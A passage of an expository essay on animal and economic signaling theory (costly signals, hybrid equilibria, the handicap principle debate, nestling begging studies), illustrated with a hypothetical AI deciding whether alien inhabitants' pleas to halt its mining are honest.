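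This is the main finding of Bergstrom and Lachmann's paper, and it does not arise only from conveniently chosen numbers. They also examined a version by Johnstone and Grafen in which both players' needs can take any value between 0 and 1. They compared costly signaling with guesswork, in which nobody signals and the holder of the resource decides from its own condition alone. Both players do better with guesswork unless their relatedness exceeds about 0.82, well above the one half between parent and child. At a relatedness of one half, the average signal costs the sender 0.063 and brings it a benefit of only 0.036.

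Costly signaling can still persist, because neither side can end it alone. If the AI expects sufferers to light fires, it will take an unburnt field to mean that nobody is hurt, so sufferers who stop burning grain go without help. Nestlings and parents can't agree on a better arrangement, but the AI can announce, before anyone lights a fire, that it will stop the mining without proof. If the chance that the inhabitants are suffering is one half, it would have no reason to go back on this, because helping everyone is then its best policy even if it learns nothing further.

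*How Wasteful is Signaling?* (Frankel and Kartik, 2026) measures the waste differently, as the share of the gain from being recognized that the sender uses up in order to be recognized. That share is exactly one half in the textbook version of Spence's model and 0.3 out of 0.8, or about 38%, in the mining example. Frankel and Kartik find that, under standard assumptions, the share does not depend on how hard the signal is to produce. If studying becomes harder, applicants study less and use up just as much value. By this reasoning, the AI would not reduce the waste by asking for a rarer crop.

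Competition makes the waste worse. Suppose the AI announces that it will close one mine, for the community that makes the largest sacrifice. Frankel and Kartik show that if each contestant's gain from winning is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the contestants sacrifice a fraction (*N* − 1)/*N* of their expected gain, where *N* is the number of contestants. Two communities would sacrifice half of it, and ten would sacrifice 90%. With many communities competing, rewarding the largest sacrifice would therefore waste nearly all the benefit the AI meant to give.

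Free signals may avoid the waste altogether. Bergstrom and Lachmann (1998), in *Signaling among relatives. III. Talk is cheap*, found that signals in Maynard Smith's game can be honest without any cost under very general conditions, and that all participants do better with them than with the costly signals studied before. But free signals carry little information, like the "mild", "moderate" and "severe" messages in cheap talk. *Cost, competition and information in communication between relatives* finds that they carry especially little when relatedness between sender and receiver is low. Free signals will therefore help settlers and inhabitants least when they care little about each other.

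### Partly honest pleas

In the example, if a fire costs less than 0.3, the cost won't stop unhurt inhabitants who care nothing for the settlers from lighting one. Such a fire may still carry some information. Kevin Zollman, Carl Bergstrom and Simon Huttegger showed in 2013 that a stable mixture of honesty and deception, called a hybrid equilibrium, can exist at low cost. In Scientific American's description of begging, hungry chicks always beg, less hungry chicks sometimes beg, and parents sometimes feed a begging chick but never a silent one.

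Suppose a fire costs 0.1, a tenth of planets have suffering inhabitants, and *v* is 0. If only sufferers lit fires, the AI would grant every plea. Unhurt inhabitants would then light fires too, since they would gain 0.3 at a cost of 0.1. Once they all did so, a fire would no longer be evidence of suffering, and the AI would go back to mining, its best choice when the chance of suffering is a tenth. Fires would then waste grain, so the unhurt would stop lighting them, and fires would become believable again. *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* (Kane and Zollman, 2015) compares this cycle to matching pennies, a game in which one player wants two coins to match and the other wants them to differ. The only equilibrium in that game is for both players to choose randomly between heads and tails.

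The mixture has to leave each side indifferent between its options. Granting a plea is worth 0.2 to the AI if the sender is suffering and −0.05 if not, so the AI is indifferent when one pleader in five is suffering. Of 1,000 planets, 100 have suffering inhabitants, all of whom plead, so 400 of the 900 unhurt populations (about 44%) must plead too. An unhurt population loses 0.1 by pleading and gains 0.3 if the AI agrees, so it is indifferent when the AI grants one plea in three.

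Sufferers prefer to plead, because a one-in-three chance of gaining 0.8 is worth about 0.27 and pleading costs only 0.1. The plea is informative because it raises the probability of suffering from 10% to 20%, and silence rules suffering out. But 67 of the 100 suffering populations plead truthfully and get nothing, while 133 populations that aren't suffering get relief.

The AI doesn't gain from the information either. It is indifferent between granting and refusing pleas, so on average the good it does for sufferers (33 × 0.2) offsets what it wastes on the others (133 × 0.05). The 500 fires leave the settlers with −0.025 per planet, so they would have been better off if nobody had ever thought of pleading. They would also have been better off with the larger fire, which gives them 0.005 per planet and leaves sufferers with a net 0.5 instead of about 0.17. Partial honesty requires a smaller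 fire, but at these numbers it is worse for everyone with something at stake.

The cost of the fire doesn't affect the share of the unhurt who plead. That share depends on what the AI stands to gain or lose, so it stays at 44% whether a fire costs 0.01 or 0.29. The cost does affect how often the AI agrees. It grants one plea in thirty at a cost of 0.01 and nearly all of them at 0.29. Lowering the cost therefore hurts sufferers, because the AI believes their pleas just as much but grants them less often.

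The mixture also requires that the AI would rather keep mining than help everyone if it didn't know which planets had suffering inhabitants. In this example, that holds if the chance of suffering is below 20%. If half of the planets had suffering inhabitants, the AI would help everyone without being asked.

The AI would do better than in the hybrid equilibrium if it could bind itself to granting slightly fewer than one plea in three, chosen by lottery. The unhurt would stop pleading, because their expected gain would be less than their loss from the fire. Sufferers would continue, so every plea would be true, and the settlers' average would rise from −0.025 to just under 0.002. But the AI would have to turn down about two out of every three pleas it knew were genuine. Without a binding promise, it would want to grant them all, and the inhabitants would foresee that.

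### Which pattern would senders and receivers reach?

Both the fully honest and the partly honest pattern are stable once they exist, but that doesn't show that evolution or learning would ever produce them. Kane and Zollman tested whether evolution would, using 1,000 random versions of the Sidney game in which costly honest signaling is an equilibrium. They started each version from 1,000 random mixtures of strategies among parents and young, and simulated evolution by letting a strategy spread if it did better than the average of its population. In almost half of the games, hardly any starting mixture led to honest signaling. Honest signaling appeared most often when the signal cost little more than the minimum needed for honesty.

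They then drew 1,000 games in which the signal's cost was too low for full honesty, and the partly honest equilibrium appeared far more often. In the last and fairest test, young could choose between a high-cost signal that would support full honesty and a low-cost one that would support partial honesty. Partial honesty was the more likely outcome in the vast majority of games. The exceptions were games where the high-cost signal cost barely enough to support full honesty and the low-cost one cost almost nothing.

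Wagner found the same pattern in Spence's education game in *The Dynamics of Costly Signaling*: full separation of able and less able workers is unlikely to emerge, and partly informative mixtures are important. In 1993, Johnstone and Grafen argued in *Dishonesty and the handicap principle* that signals need only be honest on average and that perfect honesty will almost never occur.

Kane and Zollman left chance events and mutation out of their simulations and allowed only two levels of need. They also compared full honesty with only one alternative, so their results don't show that partial honesty is the most likely of all possible outcomes. In *Exploring the importance of stochasticity to hybrid equilibria*, Chisausky, Zollman and Ruxton (2025) added chance by simulating individual senders and receivers, and found that populations still reach partial honesty and stay there over a range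 of signal costs.

The inhabitants and the AI are more likely to learn from one another's responses than to evolve together for 50,000 generations, the length of Kane and Zollman's simulations of partial honesty. In *Maynard Smith revisited*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2025) had two software agents learn the Sidney game by trial and error. In each round, the sender could stay silent, send a weak signal costing 0.25 or send a strong one costing 0.75, and the holder could then give or keep the resource. The agents were rewarded as if they were relatives. They played 500 rounds per run, choosing at random for the first 50, and the researchers ran each setting 1,000 times.

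When the holder of the resource lost a lot by giving it away and relatedness was 0.5, the sender learned to always stay silent in 83% of runs, and the holder learned to always keep the resource in 97%. When the holder lost little by giving and relatedness was 0.8, the holder learned to always give in 95% of runs, though the sender learned to always stay silent in only 46%. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi conclude that the game provides no incentive for honest signaling. They liken the second outcome to proactive prosociality, in which animals help without being asked, as some primates do when they care for others' young.

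The conclusion goes further than the experiment allows. In each run, the sender was either thirsty in every round or in none, so the holder had no changing need to learn about. The sender also chose its action from a record of the previous round's moves, which didn't include whether it was thirsty, so a rule such as "signal only when thirsty" could not have emerged. The mathematical argument that signaling never benefits the sender has a similar gap. It compares signaling with silence while keeping the holder's response fixed, but a plea is worth making only if it changes that response. The experiment does show that two learners can arrive at help given without a request, which Bergstrom and Lachmann found to be better for both sides when need is common.

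It is still hard to establish whether animals use partly honest signals. Kane and Zollman report that Zollman, Bergstrom and Huttegger suggested checking whether only some unneedy young beg and whether parents differ in how they respond. Hugh Drummond, who studies blue-footed boobies, told Scientific American that parents sometimes ignore an intensely begging chick for up to 20 minutes before feeding it. The delay could reflect the partial trust the theory predicts, or the parent could be waiting for the food to soften.

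The AI has the same problem with less data. It sees one planet and one burnt field, and it has to guess what the grain was worth to the people who burned it, because burning good grain looks the same as burning poor grain. If the fire cost them 0.3, the chance that they are suffering is close to 100%. If the grain was poor and the fire cost them only 0.1, the chance is 20%.

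## Why the price of lying matters more than the price of speaking

The burnt harvest convinces the AI only because inhabitants who aren't in pain would lose more than they gained by setting a fire of that size. The sufferers' own loss doesn't make the signal more convincing. If they could light the fire without losing their food, while anyone else who lit it still lost theirs, the AI would learn just as much.

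The table compares five ways the inhabitants might back up a plea. It uses the values from the burnt-harvest example, in which an end to the mining is worth 0.8 to inhabitants who suffer and 0.3 to those who don't. It assumes that the inhabitants don't care about the settlers' losses and that the AI grants every plea backed up in the way listed. The costs are hypothetical.

| Proof | Cost to sufferers | Cost to the unhurt | Who would offer it |
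|---|---|---|---|
| A recorded plea | 0 | 0 | Everyone |
| Burning a large harvest | 0.4 | 0.4 | Sufferers only |
| Moving the schools upwind for a season | −0.1 | 0.4 | Sufferers only |
| A long public fast | 0.6 | 0.4 | Sufferers only |
| A short public fast | 0.35 | 0.2 | Everyone |

Moving the schools makes every family worse off by 0.4 because of the travel. If the dust hurts the children, a season away from it spares them pain worth 0.5, so the honest signal leaves their families better off by 0.1 even before the AI does anything. Families whose children are not hurt would lose 0.4 to gain 0.3, so they don't move.

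Fasting is harder on sufferers because the dust has already weakened them. The long fast is still good evidence of suffering because it would cost the unhurt more than they would gain. The short fast costs sufferers 0.35, more than the smallest convincing fire did, but it is not evidence of suffering because the unhurt would fast too. A cost to honest senders is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a believable signal.

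A free proof also avoids the waste that made demanding fires a bad policy where suffering is common. The settlers do better by relying on this proof than by helping everyone, because the AI never gives up metal for inhabitants who are unhurt.

### The case against the handicap principle

Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, argue that biologists should drop Zahavi's idea that waste itself makes a signal reliable. Zahavi supposed that signals evolve under a special "signal selection" that favors waste over efficiency, but he never explained how waste would enforce honesty. Grafen's model, in which advertising reduces a weak male's chance of survival more than a strong male's, seemed to provide the missing explanation.

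According to Penn and Számadó, Grafen misread his own result. The model shows that honesty can hold if exaggerating harms a weak male more than it helps him, not that honest males must waste anything. Grafen had assumed that a male's chance of survival is his quality, a number between 0 and 1, raised to the power of his signal's strength. Under that formula every signal reduces survival, so even honest males could not avoid the loss.

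Hurd showed in 1995 that honest signals can cost nothing in games where senders choose among a few fixed signals. Theorists still thought that continuously varying signals, such as tail length, had to be costly. Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom disproved this in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language* (2001). In their simplest example, a signal costs nothing up to the sender's true quality, and any sender who signals above that level dies. Every sender then signals honestly and bears no cost.

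In their general argument, the AI closes whatever share *m* of the mines the inhabitants ask for, and this is worth *q* × *m* to inhabitants whose suffering has severity *q*. If asking cost them nothing, they would all ask for everything. Inhabitants whose suffering has severity 0.8 will ask for a share of exactly 0.8 only if, at that point, asking for a little more would cost them as much as they would gain, which is 0.8 per unit. This condition determines how steeply the cost must rise at the truthful request, but not how large the total cost must be.

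If the inhabitants pay for requests in grain, a given request has the same price for all of them. To keep every request honest, the slope of the price at each request *m* must equal *m*, which makes the price *m*²/2. Inhabitants with severity 0.8 then pay 0.32, half of the 0.64 they gain. If the price could instead depend on true severity, it could stay at zero for these inhabitants up to a request of 0.79, then bend upward so that its slope reaches 0.8 at a request of 0.8 and keeps rising. They would pay only 0.004 and have just as little reason to exaggerate. Lachmann and colleagues built smooth cost curves of this kind for Grafen's mating game and Godfray's begging game, with honest senders paying less than 0.01 and 0.001 respectively.

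Some signals in nature probably cost more than this. The main cost of a chick's begging may be the risk of attracting a predator, which is the same whether the chick is hungry or fed. If so, begging has to be costly to be honest. Burning grain also costs the same whatever the sender's state, unlike moving the schools.

Számadó and colleagues gave the general solution in 2023. Their formula covers every cost schedule that keeps senders honest in such games. In a simple case, inhabitants of severity *q* who ask for a share *m* end up with

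*q*² + *D* − *ε*(*m* − *q*)²

where *ε* is any positive number. *D* is what the act of signaling gives to honest senders, or takes from them if it is negative, and it can be any amount that depends only on *q*. The last term is zero when the request matches the truth and negative otherwise, so honesty is the best policy whatever *D* is. Paying in grain corresponds to *D* = −*q*²/2, free signals have a *D* of zero, and a positive *D* rewards the honest for speaking. The proof establishes that such schedules exist, but it can't tell the AI whether the inhabitants face one.

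*Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022) tested the idea on 196 students in Budapest. Senders were secretly blue or yellow, and all of them wanted a resource that the receiver held. Receivers earned money only by giving it to blue senders and refusing yellow ones. Senders chose between two signals. In some games, the stronger signal cost yellow senders 1,500 forints more than the weaker one and blue senders only 200 more, while the resource was worth 1,200 to a sender. In other games, the extra cost was the same for both colors, or there was none.

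Senders signaled honestly 71% of the time when the extra price depended on their color, 56% when it was the same for both colors, and 49% when there was none. The researchers also varied whether blue senders paid 100 forints for the strong signal, paid nothing or received 100, but honesty stayed between 57% and 60%. Even in the best condition, receivers made the right decision only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The prize was worth the same to both colors, so the experiment tested how people signal quality rather than need.

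### What defenders of costly signaling reply

In *Honest signalling made simple*, Chisausky, Bergstrom and colleagues also reject the handicap principle, if it means that all honest signals work through waste. They defend a narrower claim, which they call the handicap hypothesis, that in some species signals cost low-quality senders more but still cost high-quality senders a substantial amount. The shape of the cost curve determines whether honest senders bear a large cost or almost none, so they treat costly and cost-free signals as two ends of one scale.

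Much of this dispute is about words. Bergstrom and Számadó, who wrote the 2001 paper with Lachmann, now argue opposite sides from the same mathematics. Penn and Számadó deny that they are quibbling, but they find at least three meanings of "handicap" in the literature: any signal that reduces survival, a signal that costs more than it needs to, and a signal that is honest because it is costly. A peacock's tail could be a handicap in the first sense but not in the others.

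Some of the disagreement is real. In their 2025 paper, Számadó and colleagues find no unambiguous evidence that any animal's signal is honest because of its cost. They object even to talk of marginal costs, since whether a cost deters anyone depends on the benefit. They instead propose signaling trade-off theory, which holds that signals are honest when the balance of costs and benefits differs between senders in different states, and can be dishonest when it doesn't. For example, if a warning pattern costs edible and poisonous butterflies the same, both can have it. Chisausky and colleagues reply that logic can't settle which mechanism is common in nature, and that biologists need to measure more real signals.

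The two sides also disagree about efficiency. Számadó and colleagues write that high-quality senders get more back for what they put into signaling. Something like this must be true of a plea that inhabitants either make or don't make, since sufferers must gain more than they lose by pleading and the unhurt must gain less than they lose. But Chisausky and colleagues construct a graded signal for which it fails. At every signal strength, the needier sender loses more by signaling and has a smaller net gain than the other sender. The signal is still honest because the needier sender does best by signaling more strongly than the other. An AI that assumed the community gaining most from its pleas was the neediest could therefore pick the wrong one.

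Both camps would advise the AI to find out what a sender who was not suffering would lose by making the plea. Biologists have found this hard even with animals they can handle. *Real‐time social selection maintains honesty of a dynamic visual signal*, a study of cooperative fish, explains that researchers have to force animals to display unreliable signals and then measure what happens to them. The AI can't easily make an unhurt community plead, but it could study inhabitants of a continent without mines and estimate what they would lose by moving their schools, provided that their lives are otherwise similar.

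### Proving wealth and proving pain

Begging and the burnt harvest signal need. Such signals can require the same sacrifice from every sender because the response is worth more to the needy. Todd and Miller's powerful beacons signal quality, and signals of quality work if strong senders sacrifice less to send them.

Suppose the inhabitants back up their plea with a radio beacon. Powering it lowers a rich community's welfare by 0.1 and a poor one's by 0.9. Rich communities will light the beacon whether or not they are suffering, since even the unhurt gain 0.3 if the mines stop. Poor communities won't light it even if they are suffering, because relief is worth only 0.8 to them. The beacon therefore shows exactly which communities are rich, but not which are suffering.

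A beacon could even be evidence against suffering. Suppose 300 of 1,000 planets have suffering inhabitants, and the harm also makes people poor, so that a fifth of the suffering populations can build a beacon and half of the others can. The AI then sees beacons from 60 suffering populations and 350 others. A beacon lowers its estimate of the chance of suffering from 30% to about 15%, and the absence of one raises it to about 41%.

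Some of the beacon's power is needed just to reach its listener. Lachmann and colleagues distinguish this efficacy cost from the costs that keep a signal honest. A transmitter needs a lot of power to reach a listener fifty light-years away, even if the message is trivial. Dishonest signals can be extravagant too. In the model described in *The evolution of honest and dishonest signals of fighting ability*, both honest and dishonest signals grew to exaggerated sizes, and the honest ones were larger only because they doubled as weapons.

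Wealth also makes a burnt harvest a less reliable signal, since a community with full barns loses less by burning a ton of grain than a poor one does. Sometimes even a poor community has nothing to lose. Számadó and colleagues describe terminal investment, in which animals with little chance of surviving put more into sexual signals because they no longer have a future to protect. Similarly, if the inhabitants know that the mine will destroy their fields next month, they lose nothing by burning the crop, so they could burn it whether or not the mining hurts them.

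A test of suffering therefore needs a price that depends on the suffering itself. Moving the schools comes close, because the dust is what makes the move worthwhile. Számadó and colleagues predict that many honest signals rest on a choice between two benefits, which suggests another test. The AI could offer either to stop the mining or to hand over the recipe for a medicine. If the recipe were worth 0.4 to every community, those that were suffering would choose an end to the mining and the rest would choose the medicine, and nobody would have to destroy anything. But the AI would be withholding a medicine from people in agony, and an unhurt community that already had good doctors might value the recipe at only 0.1 and ask for the mining to stop.

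### Reputation

A lie can also hurt the liar later. If it loses the other side's trust, it also loses the benefit of any true messages it might have sent. *Cheap talk when interests conflict* (Silk, Kaldor and Boyd, 2000) presents a model in which low-cost signals can evolve despite a conflict of interest, as long as the same individuals deal with each other repeatedly.

Suppose the inhabitants expect new pits to hurt them in one year out of ten, and the AI will ignore them forever if it catches them in a lie. Being believed is then worth 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 a year to them, and a false plea gains them 0.3. If the AI always detects lies, lying leaves them worse off once they expect about four more years of dealings with it. If it detects one lie in ten, the threshold rises to about 38 years. If it never detects lies, they gain by lying however long they expect to deal with it.

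Lies about suffering are hard to detect because the AI can't measure past pain, so it has no way to learn afterward whether a plea was true. It could check claims about things it can observe, such as deaths or failed crops, and treat communities that reported those accurately as more trustworthy about pain. But communities that understood this would report deaths accurately and exaggerate only the pain.

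Reputation also fails to deter lying if both sides know when the relationship will end. If they know that the ore will run out in year 20, the inhabitants have no reputation to protect that year, so the AI won't believe them. They therefore have nothing to lose by lying in year 19, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. An uncertain end date avoids this. Distance is a harder problem, because two parties fifty light-years apart need a century to exchange a plea and an answer.

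Among people, gossip makes reputation much more powerful. Marsili (2025), in *How online misinformation works*, points out that someone who lies to one person can lose the trust of many others. The AI could pass its records to other machines on other planets, but this would deter the inhabitants from lying only if they expected to deal with those machines. What the AI learned from other species would affect how likely it thinks lies are in general, but it wouldn't punish these inhabitants for their own lies.

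Marsili also describes how speakers protect themselves by choosing words they can later disown. Someone who reposts a claim online, for example, can deny having endorsed it. Translation between species gives every sender the same protection. If the AI accuses the inhabitants of inventing their agony, they can answer that they reported only discomfort and that its decoder chose the wrong word. They may be right, and an AI that punished mistakes as harshly as lies would discourage honest communities from reporting their suffering.

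### Punishing liars

Male sparrows have dark throat patches that show how well they fight. Growing a large patch takes few resources, but other sparrows attack birds whose patches exaggerate their ability. Chisausky and colleagues describe similar findings in paper wasps, whose broken facial markings indicate fighting ability. Weak wasps with the markings of strong ones face more aggression. Honest animals can signal with few resources because other animals punish the cheats.

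Lachmann and colleagues see an advantage in having receivers impose the cost. If the cost lies in producing the signal, senders will look for less costly ways to produce the same effect. The inhabitants might learn to make chaff burn like grain, for instance, and the AI would have to notice. When receivers impose the cost, senders can't reduce it by finding another way to produce the signal. Receivers can also penalize only the lies that harm them. A buyer gets angry at a used-car dealer who overstates a car's fuel economy, but not at one who understates it, although both statements are false.

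Punishment works for sparrows because they can check a claim by starting a fight. Suppose the AI stops the mining when the inhabitants plead, investigates afterward, and imposes a penalty if it decides that the plea was false. Let *d* be the chance that it penalizes a false plea and *e* the chance that it mistakenly penalizes a true one. To deter inhabitants who aren't suffering from pleading, the penalty must be at least 0.3/*d*, so honest sufferers lose at least 0.3 × *e*/*d* on average.

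If the AI condemns half of all false pleas and no true ones, the penalty has to be 0.6, and honest sufferers never incur it. If it also condemns 5% of true pleas, honest sufferers lose 0.03 on average. If it can't tell true pleas from false ones at all, *e* equals *d* and they lose 0.3 on average, exactly as much as they would have lost by setting the smallest convincing fire. But the AI would inflict this loss, and chance would decide who bears it. Lachmann and colleagues find more generally that honest senders lose more when receivers sometimes misread honest signals and punish them.

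They also predict that people will fall back on costly signals when the parties meet only once, when nobody can verify the claim, or when the gain from lying would exceed any punishment the community could impose. A first plea from an unknown species may well meet all three conditions.

The inhabitants might punish false reports themselves, through courts that take false testimony seriously or through neighbors who would lose income if the mines closed and would be glad to expose a fraud. They can judge each other's pain better than the AI can, but they have little reason to punish a lie that benefits all of them. The AI should therefore rely more on the local penalty for lying when the community is divided over the mines.

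### Signals that are hard to fake

An index is a signal physically linked to the hidden state. Maynard Smith and Harper's example is a spider that shakes its web at a rival. A heavier spider shakes the web more, so a light one can't pass for heavy, however hard it tries. An index seems to avoid the problem of costs, because the sender can't fake the signal.

Chisausky and colleagues think that most supposed indices could be faked. Red deer with longer necks have deeper roars, and larger deer tend to have longer necks and fight better. But deer could evolve long necks without the strength to match. Chisausky and colleagues suggest that deer haven't done so because oversized necks would harm them more than the deception would help. They count a display as a true index only if it directly uses the hidden quality, as a difficult dance uses agility.

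Számadó and colleagues argue that an index explains how a signal works in the body but not why evolution has preserved the link between the signal and what it indicates, which requires looking at trade-offs. They also doubt that anyone can tell whether an animal is unable to fake a signal or merely has no reason to. Grafen took a similar view in 2014, writing with Biernaskie and Perry that the potential cost of faking is the fundamental element of costly signaling, whether or not honest senders bear any cost.

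A signal that is reliable when little is at stake may become unreliable when more is. Suppose the inhabitants' skin turns gray when something injures them, and turning gray on purpose takes a drug whose side effects do 0.5 units of harm. Nobody would take it to win a neighbor's sympathy worth 0.1 units, so the inhabitants could always have trusted gray skin. But a community that would gain 0.7 units by saving its sacred ground from the mines would take the drug. The inhabitants' long experience with the signal therefore doesn't show that it would be reliable in a dispute over a planet.

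Pain is also unsuited to most indices, because a healthy inhabitant can limp, eat little and move slowly. In the same way, a heavy spider can shake a web as gently as a light one, although a light spider can't shake it as hard as a heavy one. An animal can demonstrate strength by doing something difficult, but no feat is possible only for a sufferer. An index of suffering would have to be something that the body does involuntarily, like the gray skin.

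The AI would then have to know what the gray skin means. Biologists can trust a frog's croak to indicate its size because they have measured frogs. The AI can record which inhabitants turn gray and compare this with how much dust they breathe, but it has no independent measurement of their pain. Gray skin could be a response to damage that they don't feel, to heat, or to fear of the machines. Without knowing how their bodies work, which might require inspecting their brains, the AI can't tell whether gray skin is an index of pain or of something else that happens near mines.

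A species that can redesign its body could also remove the link. Suppose it costs a community 5 to alter itself so that its skin turns gray on command. A single false plea worth 0.3 would not justify that cost, but 17 of them would. The community might also make the change for an innocent reason, such as fashion or medicine, and later find that it can lie at no cost. The AI could look for records of gray skin from before the mines opened, when nobody had a reason to fake it, but these would show only how the old bodies worked.

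A species could also make itself more believable through redesign. Cronk, in *The application of animal signaling theory to human phenomena*, argues that hard-to-fake signals are favored when the interests of two groups conflict but those of particular senders and receivers converge. Settlers and inhabitants disagree about the mines as groups, but inhabitants in agony and settlers who would stop mining because of it both want the AI to recognize that agony. Sufferers therefore have a reason to build a link between their pain and some visible sign, and to invite the AI to examine it. The AI could learn little from the examination until it understood their bodies well enough to know that the link was real.

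### Displays in several channels

Animals often signal in several ways at once, by sound, posture, color and smell. Hex, Isbilen and colleagues argue that this protects honesty in *Multimodality as a safeguard of honesty in communication and language* (2026). If one channel becomes unreliable because conditions change, others can replace it. Receivers can also check the channels against each other, and a complicated display is harder to fake.

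For example, suppose it costs an unhurt inhabitant nothing to send the words, 0.02 to adopt the posture, 0.15 to change skin color and 0.2 to raise its body temperature. The cost of faking any one signal would not deter a lie that gains 0.3, but faking all four costs 0.37. The signals add no cost for an inhabitant that is suffering if its body produces them anyway.

Checking several signs together helps only if each one makes the display harder to fake. A single drug might produce both the color and the fever, and a community that has trained its members to perform the display can reuse that training. The AI also needs to know which combinations are normal. A human doctor may become suspicious when a patient's face and pulse don't match, because the doctor has seen thousands of patients. The AI would have to learn the normal pattern by watching inhabitants who didn't know it was watching,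 and it would still learn only the pattern for injury or distress in general, and couldn't single out pain.

Hex and colleagues also warn that in highly cooperative societies, the need to belong may matter more than honesty. If the inhabitants live in such a society, a family that the dust has never touched may join its neighbors' plea out of loyalty, and a family that publicly denied being hurt might lose its friends. Social pressure would then penalize honesty, and the AI could receive the same full display from every house in the valley, harmed or not.

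## How honest begging and pain displays are within one species

Biologists who study begging have an advantage over the AI because they can control how hungry a chick is before watching it beg. They therefore know the hidden state the signal is supposed to reveal. Their experiments show how much honesty to expect in favorable conditions, when sender and receiver belong to the same species and have a long shared history.

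### What a begging chick reveals

Researchers usually vary a chick's hunger by changing the time since its last meal. Redondo and Parejo-Pulido (2026), in *Effectiveness of multi-component, dynamic begging displays as honest signals of nestling hunger*, did this with spotless starlings in Spain. They took two chicks from each of 25 nests into a laboratory and taught them to expect food when they heard a recording of a parent's feeding call. The next day they played the call 30, 60 and 90 minutes after a meal, filming the chicks and recording their cries. An observer who didn't know the purpose of the study scored posture from 0 (no begging) to 4 (fully stretched and upright, sometimes with flapping wings).

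Hungrier chicks stretched higher. The last two columns of the table show what an observer should conclude from a display if they began by thinking the three waiting times were equally likely.

| Time since last meal | Displays that reach full stretch | Chance of this wait if the chick stretches fully | Chance of this wait if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 19% | 18% | 41% |
| 60 minutes | 36% | 35% | 32% |
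| 90 minutes | 48% | 47% | 26% |

A full stretch is real but weak evidence of hunger. If 48% of suffering inhabitants and 19% of the others sent a report, a report would raise the AI's probability that the mining hurts them from 30% to 52%.

Redondo and Parejo-Pulido also filmed 24 wild broods for three hours each in the morning, when parents feed most often, and scored 934 feedings. Chicks that had waited longer begged sooner and stretched higher. But posture and begging order together removed only 3% to 4% of a parent's uncertainty about how long a chick had gone without food. The waiting times for any two postures overlapped by about 76% on average.

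Part of the reason is that a chick usually reaches its highest posture at once and then sinks back through the lower ones. A chick in a middling posture is therefore often a very hungry chick that is settling down, not a moderately hungry one. Posture separates very hungry chicks from recently fed ones but reveals little about those in between, much as a sender in a cheap-talk game can convey "mild" or "severe" but not an exact degree. If the inhabitants had a posture that looked halfway between calm and frantic, the AI could easily misread it as moderate pain.

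A program trained to guess how long a chick had waited got most of its accuracy from how quickly the chick responded and how high it stretched. Most features of the calls hardly helped, although the total length of the bout did. Only three of eleven call measures varied reliably with hunger. Three or four more would have seemed to vary reliably if the analysis had ignored differences in how strongly individual chicks react to hunger. None of the earlier studies that Redondo and Parejo-Pulido reviewed had allowed for those differences, so some claims that calls are informative may be too strong.

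Starling parents manage well with this vague signal because their task is easy. They bring a single item on about 94% of visits and hand it over within about four seconds on average, so they only need to pick a hungry chick out of four or five. They also favor heavier chicks and those in convenient positions. An AI that had to choose one of ten valleys in which to switch off a machine could use a signal this vague. It would learn much less from the same signal if it had to decide whether the mining hurts anyone at all.

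The figure of 3% to 4% probably understates how much begging reveals about need, because need depends on more than the time since a meal. Small chicks stretched higher than large ones after the same time without food, and a small chick may well gain more from the next insect. The direction of the effect is also clear, since posture grew more intense with time without food or less intense after feeding in 32 of the 33 studies of posture that Redondo and Parejo-Pulido collected.

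### Does begging cost the chick anything?

In Godfray's model, begging stays honest because each extra second of begging lowers the chick's fitness. Researchers who first measured oxygen use found that begging takes little energy, which was hard to reconcile with the model. Kilner (2001), in *A growth cost of begging in captive canary chicks*, induced some chicks to beg more than others and found that the extra begging slowed their growth. Other researchers later reported that prolonged begging weakened immune responses in several species.

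In all these experiments, the researchers made some chicks beg longer by stimulating them more, and the extra disturbance may have stressed those chicks enough to slow their growth or weaken their immunity. *Escalated begging does not compromise nestling health* avoided this problem by stimulating all the chicks equally. It used 58 starling chicks, a pair of siblings from each of 29 nests. The researchers carried both siblings together to hear the same feeding call twelve times a day for two days, and gave them the same weight of food. One chick got its food as soon as it opened its mouth, and the other had to keep begging for up to half a minute longer each time.

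The second group begged for 97 seconds an hour, compared with 27 seconds for their siblings. Their average bout was slightly longer than the longest the researchers had recorded in wild nests. Yet the two groups did not differ significantly on any of 14 measures: weight, a stress hormone, seven tests of immunity, and five tests of cell damage from reactive molecules and the defenses against it.

A two-day test of 29 pairs can't rule out a small cost or a slow one. *A Long-Term Experimental Study Demonstrates the Costs of Begging* reports costs in house sparrows over five days that a shorter test had missed. However, the sparrows that begged more also received more stimulation, so the objection about stress applies to them too. *Benefits of Extra Begging Fail to Compensate for Immunological Costs*, an experiment on 24 southern shrike chicks, found that the food gained by extra begging did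 not make up for the harm. That comparison matters more for honesty than whether begging has any cost.

Kilner's result, if it holds, shows that begging can be costly, but not that the cost keeps begging honest. That would require showing that a well-fed chick would lose more than it gained by begging like a starving one. Nobody has a good way to test this, since full chicks don't beg voluntarily and drugs that make them beg can interfere with their immune systems. The loss might come from something that matters only to a full chick, such as interrupted sleep or less blood reaching the gut during digestion.

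The starling result is therefore evidence against the old requirement that begging must harm the health of an honest chick. It leaves open whether lying carries a penalty, and the study didn't test whether loud begging attracts predators or takes food from siblings who share the chick's genes. The 2026 study reduces what needs explaining in a different way. If begging reveals only whether a chick is very hungry or recently fed, there is less honesty to explain, and signals that carry no penalty can sometimes sustain that limited honesty.

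### Rivals in the nest

A chick with siblings has a reason to exaggerate its need, because food it doesn't get may go to them. *Sibling conflict and dishonest signaling in birds* (Caro, West and Griffin, 2016) tested whether this makes begging less honest by comparing 60 species, using 108 earlier studies. It measured honesty as the strength of the correlation between begging and need. The correlation was weaker in species where chicks compete with siblings in the nest, in species whose parents are likely to breed again, and in species whose parents often die or change partners. Oxford University's *Young birds less honest when competing against siblings* lists long-lived seabirds that keep one mate, such as albatrosses, among the most honest, and blackbirds and great tits among the least.

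Future siblings matter because food that a chick leaves uneaten may help its parents raise them. A chick shares on average half of its genes with full siblings and a quarter with half siblings, so it has less reason to hold back if its parents will have their next brood with other partners.

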